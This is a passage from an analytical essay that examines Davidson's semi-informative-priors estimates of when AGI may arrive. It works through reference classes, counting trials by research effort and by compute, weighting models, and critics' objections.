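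The same calculation works for Davidson's list. Ten successes that took an average of 78 years add up to 780 years of effort, or one success per 78 years. If we add 20 efforts that have each lasted 70 years without success, as AI research had by 2026, the total rises by 1,400 years to 2,180, and the rate falls to one success per 218 years. The last column uses each rate as the first-trial probability.

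| Unfinished efforts added | Total years of effort | Years per success | AGI by 2100, from the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 780 | 78 | 36% |
| 20 | 2,180 | 218 | 22% |
| 32 | 3,020 | 302 | 18% |
| 100 | 7,780 | 778 | 9% |

Davidson lowers his cautious estimate by a factor of three to allow for the missing failures. In this illustration, about 22 unfinished efforts would lower the rate by the same factor, and 32 would lower it to about his 1/300. He in effect assumes two or three long, unfinished efforts for every success.

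That may be too cautious for the rates shown, which assume a constant chance each year. If we match half-lives, as with the conjectures, a constant annual chance of 1/302 becomes a first-trial probability of about 1/210, and justifying 1/300 would then take about fifty unfinished efforts. Nobody has counted the unfinished efforts, and the count would depend on whether curing cancer is one effort or two hundred and on whether alchemy is included.

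### Is persistence a sign of promise?

Davidson gives two reasons for not making a larger correction. In his model, a trial is a year of sustained effort by a serious field, and he argues that people would not sustain the effort for long if AGI were a hopeless goal. Many years of trials therefore suggest that AI research is more like the successes on his list than the failures he left out. He also thinks AGI is more like the successes because experts believe it is feasible. He says these points only slightly address the problem.

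Persistence does rule out many dead ends. In the study of 101 medical findings, a technology that had not led to a published study in humans within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to do so later. AI research has lasted far longer than that, so it would be wrong to compare it with ideas that researchers dropped after a decade. But the unfinished efforts in the table had all lasted 70 years too. We can't use persistence to distinguish AGI from fusion, and investors are now putting more money into fusion than ever.

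A field can also survive because its by-products are useful. AI researchers produced programs that could play chess, recognise speech and translate documents, and companies would have paid for them even if AGI had been a thousand years away. Fusion research has produced less that can be sold, so its survival is arguably better evidence that people believed in the goal.

Commercial interest may be a better sign than persistence. Among the 101 medical findings, those with an author from industry reached clinical testing about eight times as fast as the others, though the true figure could plausibly be from three to nineteen. Companies may have chosen the findings most likely to work. Even so, a forecaster who knew only that several of the world's largest companies were funding AGI research would have some reason to expect faster progress than in an ordinary academic field.

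Expert belief in feasibility is weaker evidence than Davidson suggests, because experts also thought the Japanese goals were feasible, and roughly three in ten of those goals were not even partly achieved.

The factor of three also leaves little room for Davidson's other reasons for caution. If he started from 1/100, adjusting for the missing failures alone gives 1/300, with no further reduction for the possibility that AGI is unusually ambitious or requires thousands of separate systems. If he started from 1/50, the same adjustment gives 1/150, and the other reasons account for the remaining factor of two. Davidson does not say which starting point he used. Someone who starts from 1/100 and also thinks AGI is twice as hard as the achievements on the list would get 1/600, which implies an 11% chance of AGI by 2100.

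## Technological innovation as a reference class

Some entries on Davidson's list of research successes, such as steam power and electrification, stand out for how much they changed the economy. AGI would presumably change it at least as much, since it could do nearly all the intellectual work people now do. A forecaster can therefore ask how often technology has had effects on that scale.

People rarely overlook technological upheavals this large, so this class is less prone to the problem of unrecorded failures, which make research look too successful. But the resulting probability depends heavily on how large a change must be to count.

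### Two revolutions in 10,000 years

Davidson counts only technological developments that transform both work and society. He finds two good candidates: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution* gives a reason to count nothing smaller, concluding that the gains in human well-being since then are vastly larger than any earlier fluctuation.

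Two revolutions in about 10,000 years is an average of one every 5,000 years. A first-trial probability of 1/5000 would give AGI a 1.6% chance of arriving by 2100. This and all later figures for 2100 are estimates as of the end of 2020. Davidson thinks 1.6% is too low and, as with the early start dates, gives ancient years less weight. He assumes that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. If technology improves by 2% in one year and 1% in another, the first year has twice the chance.

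The calculation then has four steps:

1. Count the transformative developments so far, which gives two.
2. Add up all the technological progress in history and express it as a number of years at the pace of 1957, the first year of trials. Davidson's figures imply between 80 and 260 such years.
3. Divide the first number by the second. The chance of a transformative development in 1957 was between 2/260 and 2/80, or between 1/130 and 1/40.
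4. Treat this as a ceiling for AGI. AGI is only one of the developments that could transform the world, so it can't be more likely than all of them together.

The range in the second step is wide because there is no natural unit for comparing a plough with a jet engine. If technology was improving by 2% a year in 1957, 260 years at that pace would make it about 170 times better, while 80 years would make it only about five times better. Both are defensible estimates of how much technology has improved since the first farmers.

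In his full report, Davidson uses the strict end of the range and concludes that N should be above 130, which limits the probability of AGI by 2100 to 29%. In his summary he settles on 100, which allows up to 33%. The lenient end would allow an N as low as 40 and a probability as high as 44%. He offers no best guess from this class, and nobody could derive one from it without knowing how much of the total chance belongs to AGI.

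The 29% limit is also slightly stricter than the evidence requires, because Davidson's usual formula uses one virtual success, while this record contains two real ones. If two revolutions came in the equivalent of 260 years, and another 64 years then passed without a third, the chance of at least one more by 2100 is 36%. Under step four, this is only an upper limit on the probability of AGI.

### How little two cases settle

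Two events are compatible with very different underlying rates. The standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number of events runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Over the equivalent of 260 years, that implies an annual probability between about 1/1070 and 1/36. The upper bound on the probability of AGI by 2100 could then be anywhere from 7% to 45%, a wider range than the one Davidson considers reasonable.

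This assumes that the two revolutions were independent outcomes of the same random process. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) explain the Industrial Revolution with a model in which people make new goods by combining or modifying old ones. In their model, this process has been the same for at least 200,000 years and was bound to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden take-off. If they are right, the Industrial Revolution was the late stage of one continuous process, and we can infer little from the number of take-offs so far about when to expect another.

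Also, no one was trying to bring about either revolution. The Neolithic Revolution took about 2,000 years even within a single region, whereas somebody could build AGI in a particular month. Davidson acknowledges that there may be no past developments with an impact comparable to AGI's, in which case the count is zero and the method gives no rate.

He still finds the class somewhat informative, because he thinks a technology's impact is relevant to how hard it is to develop. That seems right up to a point. People have strong reasons to pursue enormously useful technologies, so they have probably already found most of the easy ones. But a valuable technology may also be missing because something it depends on has only just become available. Nobody could have built AGI before computers existed, even if it turns out to be easy with good ones. The atomic bomb had an enormous impact and was also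 the quickest achievement on Davidson's list.

This reference class helps quantify a common objection, that AGI would change too much to be realistic. The objection depends on such changes being rare, and Davidson's calculation suggests that, at the current pace of technology, they are not rare enough to rule out AGI this century. Someone who doubts that AGI would be transformative has no reason to accept the ceiling this class places on its probability.

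### Counting smaller changes

Economists use a looser category, general-purpose technologies, for inventions such as electricity that spread through most of the economy and lead to many further inventions. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them in *Economic Transformations* (2005). Their list begins with the domestication of plants and animals, includes writing, iron, printing, the steam engine and the computer, and ends with nanotechnology.

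The list offers a rough test of Davidson's assumption that the rate of big developments depends on technological progress rather than the passage of time. Ten of the 24 developments arrived in the more than 10,000 years before 1750, and 14 have arrived since. If they were spread evenly over time, the expected number since 1750 would be about 0.5. Some of the clustering comes from how people make such lists. For example, railways and iron steamships have separate entries although both used steam, while the domestication of every crop from wheat to maize is a single entry. But the list would have to be very uneven for this to explain the whole difference.

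The same list can help choose between 80 and 260 years. About 20 of the technologies were in use by 1957. Counting the progress up to then as equivalent to 260 years predicts about four more between 1957 and 2005, while counting it as 80 years predicts 12. The list has about four: lean production, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology. This gives some support to 260 years, the strict end of Davidson's range, though the list reflects one group's judgement about what to include.

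The table shows how the choice of standard changes the ceiling.

| Standard | Number by 1957 | Yearly chance in 1957 | Ceiling on AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution only | 1 | 1/260 to 1/80 | 20% to 36% |
| Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | 2 | 1/130 to 1/40 | 29% to 44% |
| General-purpose technologies | about 20 | 1/13 to 1/4 | 51% to 54% |

The last row is close to the 55% that comes from Laplace's rule, so it excludes almost nothing. Since 1750 a new general-purpose technology has appeared about once every 18 years, which would mean about four more between 2027 and 2100. This rate is weak evidence about whether one of them will be AGI, because AI that fell well short of AGI could easily count as a general-purpose technology, just as electric motors did without replacing every kind of physical work.

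### Shorter gaps between revolutions

Another way to estimate the frequency of revolutions is to check whether they are coming closer together. The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed Davidson's report, has modelled economic history as a sequence of growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The economy grows at a steady percentage rate within each mode, and each mode has grown roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings.

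Hanson's model measures time in doublings of the economy. Eight doublings took thousands of years under farming, but at 3% growth they take less than two centuries. Hanson concluded that the pattern weakly suggests a new growth mode within about a century. His model and Davidson's calculation both imply more frequent revolutions when the economy or technology is advancing quickly, but Hanson's also implies that the next revolution would speed up growth enormously.

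*The next technological revolution could come this century* does a simpler calculation with the lengths of the gaps. About 2,900 centuries passed between the emergence of *Homo sapiens* and the Neolithic Revolution, and about 88 between the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, so the second gap was about 33 times shorter. If the next gap shrinks by the same factor, it will last about 270 years. Counting from 1800, that puts the next revolution around 2070.

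The date is very imprecise. Farming spread slowly, and the same source gives figures for the second gap ranging from 58 to 118 centuries, depending on the dates used for the start or end of the Neolithic Revolution. A gap of 58 centuries puts the next revolution around 1916, while a gap of 118 puts it around 2280. Two gaps also give only one ratio, which is not enough to check whether the gaps shrink by a regular factor. A revolution this century would fit the pattern, but so would one two centuries later.

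*Phase transitions and AGI* sensibly treats the historical pattern alone as a fairly weak reason to expect transformative growth within a century, and gives more weight to the economist Michael Kremer's explanation for it. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people, so growth accelerates. The acceleration stopped when richer families began having fewer children. If AI can substitute for human labour, growth in AI could make up for slower population growth, and the acceleration could resume. This is a reason to expect AI to have a large effect on growth, but it doesn't show when anyone will build AI that can substitute for human labour.

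### Ten technologies at once

Davidson also checks his method by applying it to other technologies. He gives AGI a reasonable chance mainly because a serious field is trying to build it. By the same argument, every other technology that could change the world and has a serious field trying to build it would also have a reasonable chance. If the method implied that several world-changing technologies would arrive every decade, that would be a strong reason to distrust it.

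He supposes that researchers were pursuing ten such technologies in 2020, and that he would expect fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed within ten years, so he concludes that N should be above 100. If he expected fewer than 0.25 to succeed, N should be above 300.

These figures are roughly right if every field has already gone 64 years without success, as AI research has. The chance that one technology arrives in the next ten years is then 10/(N + 73), and the expected number of successes among ten is 100/(N + 73). That comes to 0.58 when N is 100 and 0.27 when N is 300, both slightly above his limits. The table gives the exact minimum for these and some other assumptions.

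| Technologies pursued | Most successes expected in ten years | Smallest N allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 127 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 327 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 327 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1,177 |

The last row uses the standard of the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. A yearly chance of 1/130 means about 0.08 transformative developments in a decade, far fewer than the 0.5 that Davidson allows. If all ten technologies were on that scale, the first-trial probability for each would have to be below about 1/1200. But if each had only a one-in-ten chance of proving that important once built, N could be as low as 52. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how long the list is and how much its entries would matter, and we have no good data on either.

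The limit also applies to the ten technologies together, not to AGI in particular. Suppose a forecaster accepts half a success per decade but gives AGI a first-trial probability of 1/50. The other nine must then average about 1/142, compared with 1/127 if all ten were equal. This small adjustment would be reasonable if AGI were a central aim of its field and most of the others were side projects.

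Davidson says he puts "very little stock" in the precise numbers and isn't sure what a fuller analysis would suggest. He thinks a first-trial probability above 1/100 might lead to implausible predictions elsewhere, but he found no good argument that lower values would. The check gives some reason to doubt his optimistic estimate of 1/50, but almost no reason to prefer 1/300 to 1/100.

Another worry is that the method would give a fair chance to any fantastic event, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be very different, because no serious field is looking for the stone, people failed to find it for many centuries, and a forecaster should put much more weight on its being impossible. The number of people looking has also fallen, whereas the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. This answers the worry about alchemy, but the method might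 still be too generous to ambitious and respectable projects such as fusion power. The list of ten is meant to address that concern.

### Would AGI make this century too special?

A more general version of the objection is that a century containing AGI would be extraordinary, and extraordinary claims need very good evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to work out how good the evidence has to be by comparing the claim to a founder's claim that their start-up will be the next Google. Most start-ups don't become anything like Google, even when their founders expect it, so the founder has to explain what makes this one different.

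The corresponding argument about AI begins with the number of centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so a century chosen at random has a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is less than 1 in 10 million.

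Karnofsky says this is close to his own biggest source of doubt, but replies that the present century is not a random one. If humanity has billions of years ahead, people alive today are among the very first, and early decisions may matter more. For most of the past there were also few people and hardly any cumulative technology. He suggests counting the centuries from now until humanity launches a stable civilisation across the galaxy, which he thinks could reasonably happen within the next 1,000 centuries. That gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive.

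He then points to growth and technology. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and science may have advanced more in the past five centuries than in all the time before. Growth can't continue at today's rate for more than about another 80 centuries. People built the first programmable electronic computers less than a century ago, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort put into AI by then.

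This is a good reply to the argument from random centuries, and it resembles Davidson's reason for not counting Bronze Age years equally. But it doesn't remove the burden of proof. Karnofsky concedes that 1 in 1,000 is still about a hundred times lower than his estimate of the probability that this is the most important century, so evidence about AI has to close the rest of the gap.

Another objection is that the economy doesn't change that fast. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* cites a definition of transformative AI that requires growth of 20% to 30% a year. Karnofsky answers that two centuries is a short period to judge by. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* covers world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and over that period growth mostly accelerated. Karnofsky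 says that continuing the trend would produce explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warns against relying on the projection.

The recent record is less favourable to Karnofsky. World output has doubled about three times since 1965, but annual growth has fallen from about 6% to about 3%. In earlier history, three doublings normally left the economy growing faster than before. Growth today is therefore unusual both for being very fast by the standards of the past 10,000 years and for having slowed over so many doublings. Karnofsky suggests that the lack of acceleration could be a temporary interruption. It could equally mean that the fastest growth is over, and we can't tell which from the long-run data.

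Sceptics sometimes use a reference class of claims instead of events. Religious movements have often announced that some unseen force was about to sweep society away, and many campaigners have believed that their cause mattered more than any other. Nearly all of them were wrong. Karnofsky replies that one has to compare the arguments and the people making them. The record of failed prophecies is a good reason not to believe in AGI just because somebody is excited about it, but it has little bearing on an estimate based on how long research projects take.

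Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different problem with Karnofsky's framing. The claim that this is the most important century is much stronger than the claim that AGI will arrive this century. AI could cause a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and many equally large changes could follow. Ngo thought the number of later revolutions could change the probability of the stronger claim by a factor of ten or even a hundred, but make little difference to what people should do now.

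Karnofsky gives the two claims different probabilities. For this to be the most important century, he requires two things to happen after transformative AI arrives. Humans must stop being the main force in world events, and whatever replaces them must be able to create a stable civilisation that lasts for billions of years. He gives each step at least an even chance if the previous one happens, so if transformative AI arrives, the probability that this is the most important century is at least one in four.

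A low prior that this century is the most important limits the probability of AGI only to the extent that AGI would make its century the most important. If the prior is 1 in 1,000 and AGI has a one-in-four chance of making its century the most important, the probability of AGI this century can't be more than 0.4%. If AGI is instead one of a hundred equally important revolutions, that chance falls to one in a hundred and the limit rises to 10%. The argument therefore sets a much lower limit for people who think AGI would settle the whole future than for people who expect it to be one large change among many.

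## Combining the classes into one estimate

The reference classes give different kinds of estimate, so a forecaster can't simply average them. The history of ambitious research sets a minimum for the probability of AGI, the history of transformative technology sets a maximum, and only the mathematical conjectures give a single figure. Davidson summarises his four classes as follows, counting one trial a year from 1956 and forecasting from the end of 2020.

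| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious field is trying to develop | at least 1% | at least 7% | most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | at most 9% | at most 33% | some |
| Other ambitious technologies that researchers are now pursuing | at most 9% | at most 33% | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | least |

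### Choosing N by judgement

The minimum in the table corresponds to an N of 1,000 and the maximum to an N of 100. Davidson gets the minimum by deciding that a serious field deserves at least a 5% chance of success in its first fifty years. This requires N to be no more than 951, which he rounds to 1,000. For the maximum, he rounds the 1/130 he derived from the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions.

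Any N between 100 and 1,000 satisfies these limits. Davidson didn't try a formula for choosing among them, because he didn't think a precise one would be useful. His best guess of 300 matches his cautious reading of the list of research successes, the class with the most weight. In effect, that class supplies the central estimate and the others mainly limit the range. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. A factor of three around 1/300 covers 1/900 to 1/100, nearly his whole range.

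Using a formula instead of judgement to combine the classes would have changed the estimate little. Giving equal starting weight to 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1000, and adjusting for the failures up to 2020, produces a 17% probability of AGI by 2100, compared with 18% from 1/300 alone. A formula would also have needed a weight for each class, which would itself have been chosen by judgement.

Davidson did not pick the four classes for being the most relevant to AGI. He picked them because he could get a usable limit or estimate out of each. Besides ancient ambitions such as immortality and alchemy, his reviewers proposed several others, which a note in Open Philanthropy's original edition of the report lists:

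- hard business problems
- the time between the conception of a technology and its realisation, such as computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers
- the progress of automation, with AGI as the point at which machines do 90% of today's jobs
- the growth of the world economy, with AGI as some milestone in world output

He isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would suggest. In the class of conceptions and realisations, for example, computers took about a century from Babbage's designs to Turing's, while flight took more than two thousand years. An N of 100 gives a 33% chance of AGI by 2100, and an N of 2,000 gives less than 4%. The last two suggestions on the list would also change the method from counting how often projects succeed to extending a trend.

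### Counting research instead of years

If each year is one trial, 1959 counts as much as 2019, although far more people were working on AI in 2019. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with trials that depend on the amount of research, and again with trials that depend on the amount of computing power used. When either grows quickly, many trials fall within a few years.

Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He rejects the more obvious choice of counting each researcher-year as a trial. In a field that grows exponentially, most of the work ever done falls in the most recent decades, so that definition would concentrate the probability of AGI in a period of about twenty years. It would also leave the forecaster just as hopeful about the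 next year after a thousand years of failure.

He supports this choice with a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier and negative if they make them harder. Davidson takes φ to be below 1, because the number of researchers has grown exponentially for decades while technology has kept improving at a roughly constant percentage rate. Adding up progress over time then gives A proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. If φ is 0.5, A is proportional to R squared, so each 1% increase in R improves technology by about 2%, however much research has already been done. If every 1% improvement in AI has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then every 1% increase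 in total research also has a constant chance of producing it.

To connect this with the earlier estimates, Davidson needs to know how much growth in research a normal year contains. He uses the American research workforce, which grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. In a field growing at that rate, a year is worth exactly one of the old trials, and nothing changes. He assumes that AI research grows by 11% a year, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown at about that rate for two decades. Each year is then worth about 2.5 old trials. (His shorter summary divides 11 by 4 and gets 3.75, which should be 2.75.)

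The 16 years from 2021 to 2036 now contain about 40 trials, and the 64 years before them contain about 159 failures. With N at 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is

40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8%

This is about twice the 4% that calendar years give, rather than 2.5 times, because faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials.

Choosing a normal growth rate is itself a reference class problem. Large fields dominate the 4.3% average, and small fields may typically grow faster. If 8.6% is normal for a field like AI, the estimate for 2036 falls to 5.1%. The growth rates for AI research in Davidson's sources also vary, from 3% to 21% a year. With 4.3% as normal, that range produces estimates from about 3% to 11%.

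### Counting computing power

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used in the largest AI training run so far. Training means adjusting an AI model until it performs well on many examples.

Davidson sets the first-trial probability in two ways, one of which compares computation with research. OpenAI found that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. If AI research grew by 11% a year, total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson concludes that doubling research is equivalent to about five doublings of computation, so an increase of about 20% in computation counts as one old trial.

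The other way starts from biology, with two alternative assumptions:

- Lifetime: there is a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first thirty years, which he puts at 10^24 operations.
- Evolution: there is a 50% chance by the time a training run uses as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, or about 10^41 operations. Failures count only after a run has used 10^21, enough to run a human brain for about two weeks.

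The evolutionary assumption gives a higher probability for 2036 than the lifetime assumption, even though it requires far more computation. Under the evolutionary assumption, failures count only from 10^21 operations, a level developers had passed only recently, so few had accumulated by 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23. Under the lifetime assumption, failures count from 1956 and AGI had about an even chance of arriving by 2020, so its failure to arrive counts heavily against that assumption.

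Davidson's estimates for 2036 are as follows.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The 15% is an average over two levels of spending on the largest training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion, and over four methods, three of which depend on estimates of the computation in brains. On its own, the comparison with research gives only about 10%. Davidson admits that the biological assumptions depart somewhat from the spirit of his report, which was meant to ignore how anyone might build AGI. In his final calculation he uses a single spending figure, $1 billion by 2036, and assumes that the price of computation falls a hundredfold over the same period.

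The choice of trial matters much less for 2100. Davidson assumes that after 2036 AI research grows at the normal 4.3% a year, spending on the largest training run stays constant, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. With N at 300, the probability of AGI by 2100 is about 21% whether trials are measured in research or in computation by comparison with research, and 18% if they are calendar years. Rapid growth makes trials happen sooner, but it can't continue until the end of the century. For example, if the number of AI researchers grew by 12.9% a year until 2100, they would make up about 5% of the world's population.

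### Growth since 2020

GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. To reach $1 billion in 2036, spending on the largest run would have to grow by about 40% a year, reaching roughly $35 million in 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. His figure may include more than the final training run, but it is far above Davidson's central path and even above the path to $100 billion, which passes through about $30 million in 2023. Davidson had described $1 billion as conservative compared with Cotra's projections, which have turned out to be closer.

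Higher spending raises the estimate by only a few percentage points. If the largest run in 2036 costs $100 billion instead of $1 billion, and computation is counted by comparison with research, the probability of AGI rises from 9% to 12% by 2036 and from 21% to 24% by 2100. The increase is small because spending a hundred times as much adds fewer than seven doublings to the more than fifty that the largest run had already undergone since 1956.

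Better information about algorithms has the opposite effect. According to the retrospective on Cotra's report, algorithms have become about 200% more efficient each year, which is 11 doublings in seven years. If research again doubled in that time, one doubling of research would be worth 11 doublings of computation instead of five, and the 9% for 2036 would fall to about 5%. Oddly, faster progress makes AGI look less likely, because Davidson uses the improvement in algorithms only to work out how much computation matters relative to research. A forecaster who thinks the improvement brings AGI closer has to add that as separate evidence.

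The growth of research is harder to check. Davidson found no source that directly counted AI researchers over time, so he relied on papers. Counting people has since become a worse measure of research effort, because AI systems now do some of the research. Davidson's projections assume that AI does none, according to a note in Open Philanthropy's edition. Suppose AI makes the effective number of researchers grow by 50% a year from 2027 to 2036, after which growth returns to 4.3%. As of the end of 2026, counting research would then give a 28% chance of AGI by 2100. If growth were instead 11% a year until 2036, the chance would be 19%.

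Spending and AI's contribution to research therefore raise the estimate, and only the correction for algorithms clearly lowers it.

### Mixing the models

Davidson combines the three ways of counting by giving each a starting weight, then changing the weights according to how well each model predicted the record. This set of weights over rival models is called a hyperprior.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models. Under the first, there was a 50% chance that nobody would develop AGI by 2020, and under the second, a 25% chance. Nobody did, and that outcome was twice as likely under the first model, so Bayes' theorem raises the first model's weight from 50% to 67% and lowers the second's to 33%. The forecast is the average of the two models' probabilities, using the new weights.

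Adjusting the weights has the largest effect when one of the models is very optimistic. Davidson tries equal initial weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. If the weights never changed, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 9.5%. After 64 failures, the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to about 7%, and the probability is 5.4%. Within his preferred range, from 1/1000 to 1/100, adjusting the weights changes the 2036 estimate by less than one percentage point.

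For his central estimate, Davidson mixes six models. The starting weights in the table are his, and the other figures follow from his assumptions.

| Model | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Weight at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 18% |
| Research | 30% | 65% | 26% | 21% |
| Computation, compared with research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 21% |
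| Computation, lifetime | 10% | 51% | 7% | 25% |
| Computation, evolution | 15% | 89% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The probabilities in the last column, each multiplied by the weight beside it, add up to 20%, Davidson's central estimate for 2100. The same calculation gives 7% to 8% for 2036.

The evolutionary model began with only 15% of the weight, but it contributes about six percentage points of Davidson's 20% estimate for 2100. The lifetime model contributes nearly two more. Without these two biological models, the estimate would be about 16%. About two-fifths of the 20% therefore comes from estimates of how much computation brains and evolution performed, although people often describe it as the result of comparing AGI with past technologies.

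His range for 2100 runs from 5% to 35%. For the low estimate, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and half a virtual success, ignores computation, and gives 20% weight to AGI being impossible. For the high estimate, he uses 1/100, puts 40% of the weight on research and 40% on computation, starts the count in most of the models around 2000 or later, and allows spending to reach $100 billion. He considers both estimates quite extreme because all the inputs to each one push it in the same direction. He set all the weights by intuition.

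Six more years without AGI, through the end of 2026, reduce the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 from 20% to about 18%. Raising the spending assumption to $100 billion leaves the estimate at about 18%, because the extra computation adds failed trials before that date as well as more trials after it.

### If AGI might be impossible

In every other model in the table, AGI eventually arrives if people keep increasing their efforts for long enough. Davidson also gives some weight to the possibility that AGI never arrives. He uses the same weight to cover the view that AGI needs so many separate advances that a century of work has almost no chance of producing it. Removing this weight would raise his estimate for 2100 from 20% to 23%.

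Failures always increase the weight on impossibility, because a record without AGI is certain if AGI is impossible. How much they increase it depends on the alternative. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule, under which the chance of 64 failures in a row was 1/65. By the end of 2020, the weight on impossibility is

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 1/65) = 94%

Davidson puts this figure at 92%, but the formula gives 94%. If the forecaster had instead assigned the 80% to a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of 64 failures would have been 61%, and the weight on impossibility would have risen only to 29%.

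| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 1% | 3% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 6% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6% | 23% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3% | 14% |
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1% | 6% |

The most optimistic forecaster in 1956 therefore becomes the most pessimistic by 2020. Someone who was sure that AGI would be easy if it were possible at all should treat decades of failure as strong evidence that it isn't possible. Davidson considers such large shifts implausible, which he takes as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100.

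### Objections to choosing and mixing classes

Forecasters can bias an estimate through their choice of reference classes, for example by comparing AGI with alchemy to get a low probability or with the atomic bomb to get a high one. Epoch AI notes that this choice makes a very big difference to the conclusions. Davidson's defence is that he deliberately used some classes that point to high probabilities and some that point to low ones. He also published a tool that lets readers enter their own inputs, which makes the effect of a biased choice easy to see but doesn't prevent one.

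Bias can also be unintentional. Davidson chose his range knowing that 64 years of research had failed to produce AGI, and he acknowledges that this may have influenced him. If it did, he counted the failures twice and his range is too low. The classes also overlap. Steam power, electricity and computers appear among both the research successes and the general-purpose technologies, so agreement between those classes is weaker support than agreement between independent data sets would be.

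Testing the method on old cases would be a better answer. Davidson suggests collecting the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to them, and checking whether its probabilities were about right. The Japanese surveys offer similar material.

In 2021, the safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people had come to use the term "outside view" for many different methods, including extending trends, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't show that these other methods do. He recommended dropping the term and naming the particular method instead.

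His criticism applies to much of the 20%. Only the conjectures come with a reasonably complete count of successes and failures, as Flyvbjerg's roads do, and Davidson gives them the least weight. The rest combines a list of successes, projections of research and spending, and an average with intuitive weights. Davidson acknowledges stretching the term, but the method's success with road budgets is little reason to trust his result, so each part has to be judged on its own evidence.

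According to Open Philanthropy's edition of the report, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed it, suggested the link between reference classes and the number of virtual successes. A forecaster who has only loose analogies should use fewer virtual successes. AGI is clearly such a case, which favours the bottom of Davidson's preferred range of 0.5 to 1. His central estimate uses 1, and changing this to 0.5 lowers his combined probability for 2036 only from 7.3% to 6.6%. Mixing models with different first-trial probabilities already makes the forecaster learn faster from failure, so reducing the number all the way to 0.5 would go slightly too far.

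Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) raises a problem of presentation by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers whose readers have to dig for them. Davidson's report requires some digging. The low estimate uses half a virtual success, but this appears only in an appendix, not in the main table of inputs. For the high estimate, the main table has research growing by 16% a year, while the appendix gives 11% for the same model. These problems don't invalidate the 20% estimate, but a reader who wants to know why it isn't 10% or 30% has to reconstruct the calculation.

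A reader commenting on Epoch AI's explainer went further and called the whole approach useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. No particular event in 1957 was a trial that could have succeeded or failed at producing AGI. But an N of 300 means that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years, and people can argue about that directly without referring to trials. The comment is a better objection to treating 1/300 as a measurable quantity.

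Joe Halpern, the computer scientist who commented on the conjectures, objected to using a single number. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads. One toss should hardly change anyone's view of the fair coin, but a few tosses could considerably change their view of the other. Halpern would keep a set of probability models and adjust the weight of each as evidence comes in. Averaging them into one figure, as Davidson does, discards how confident the forecaster is.

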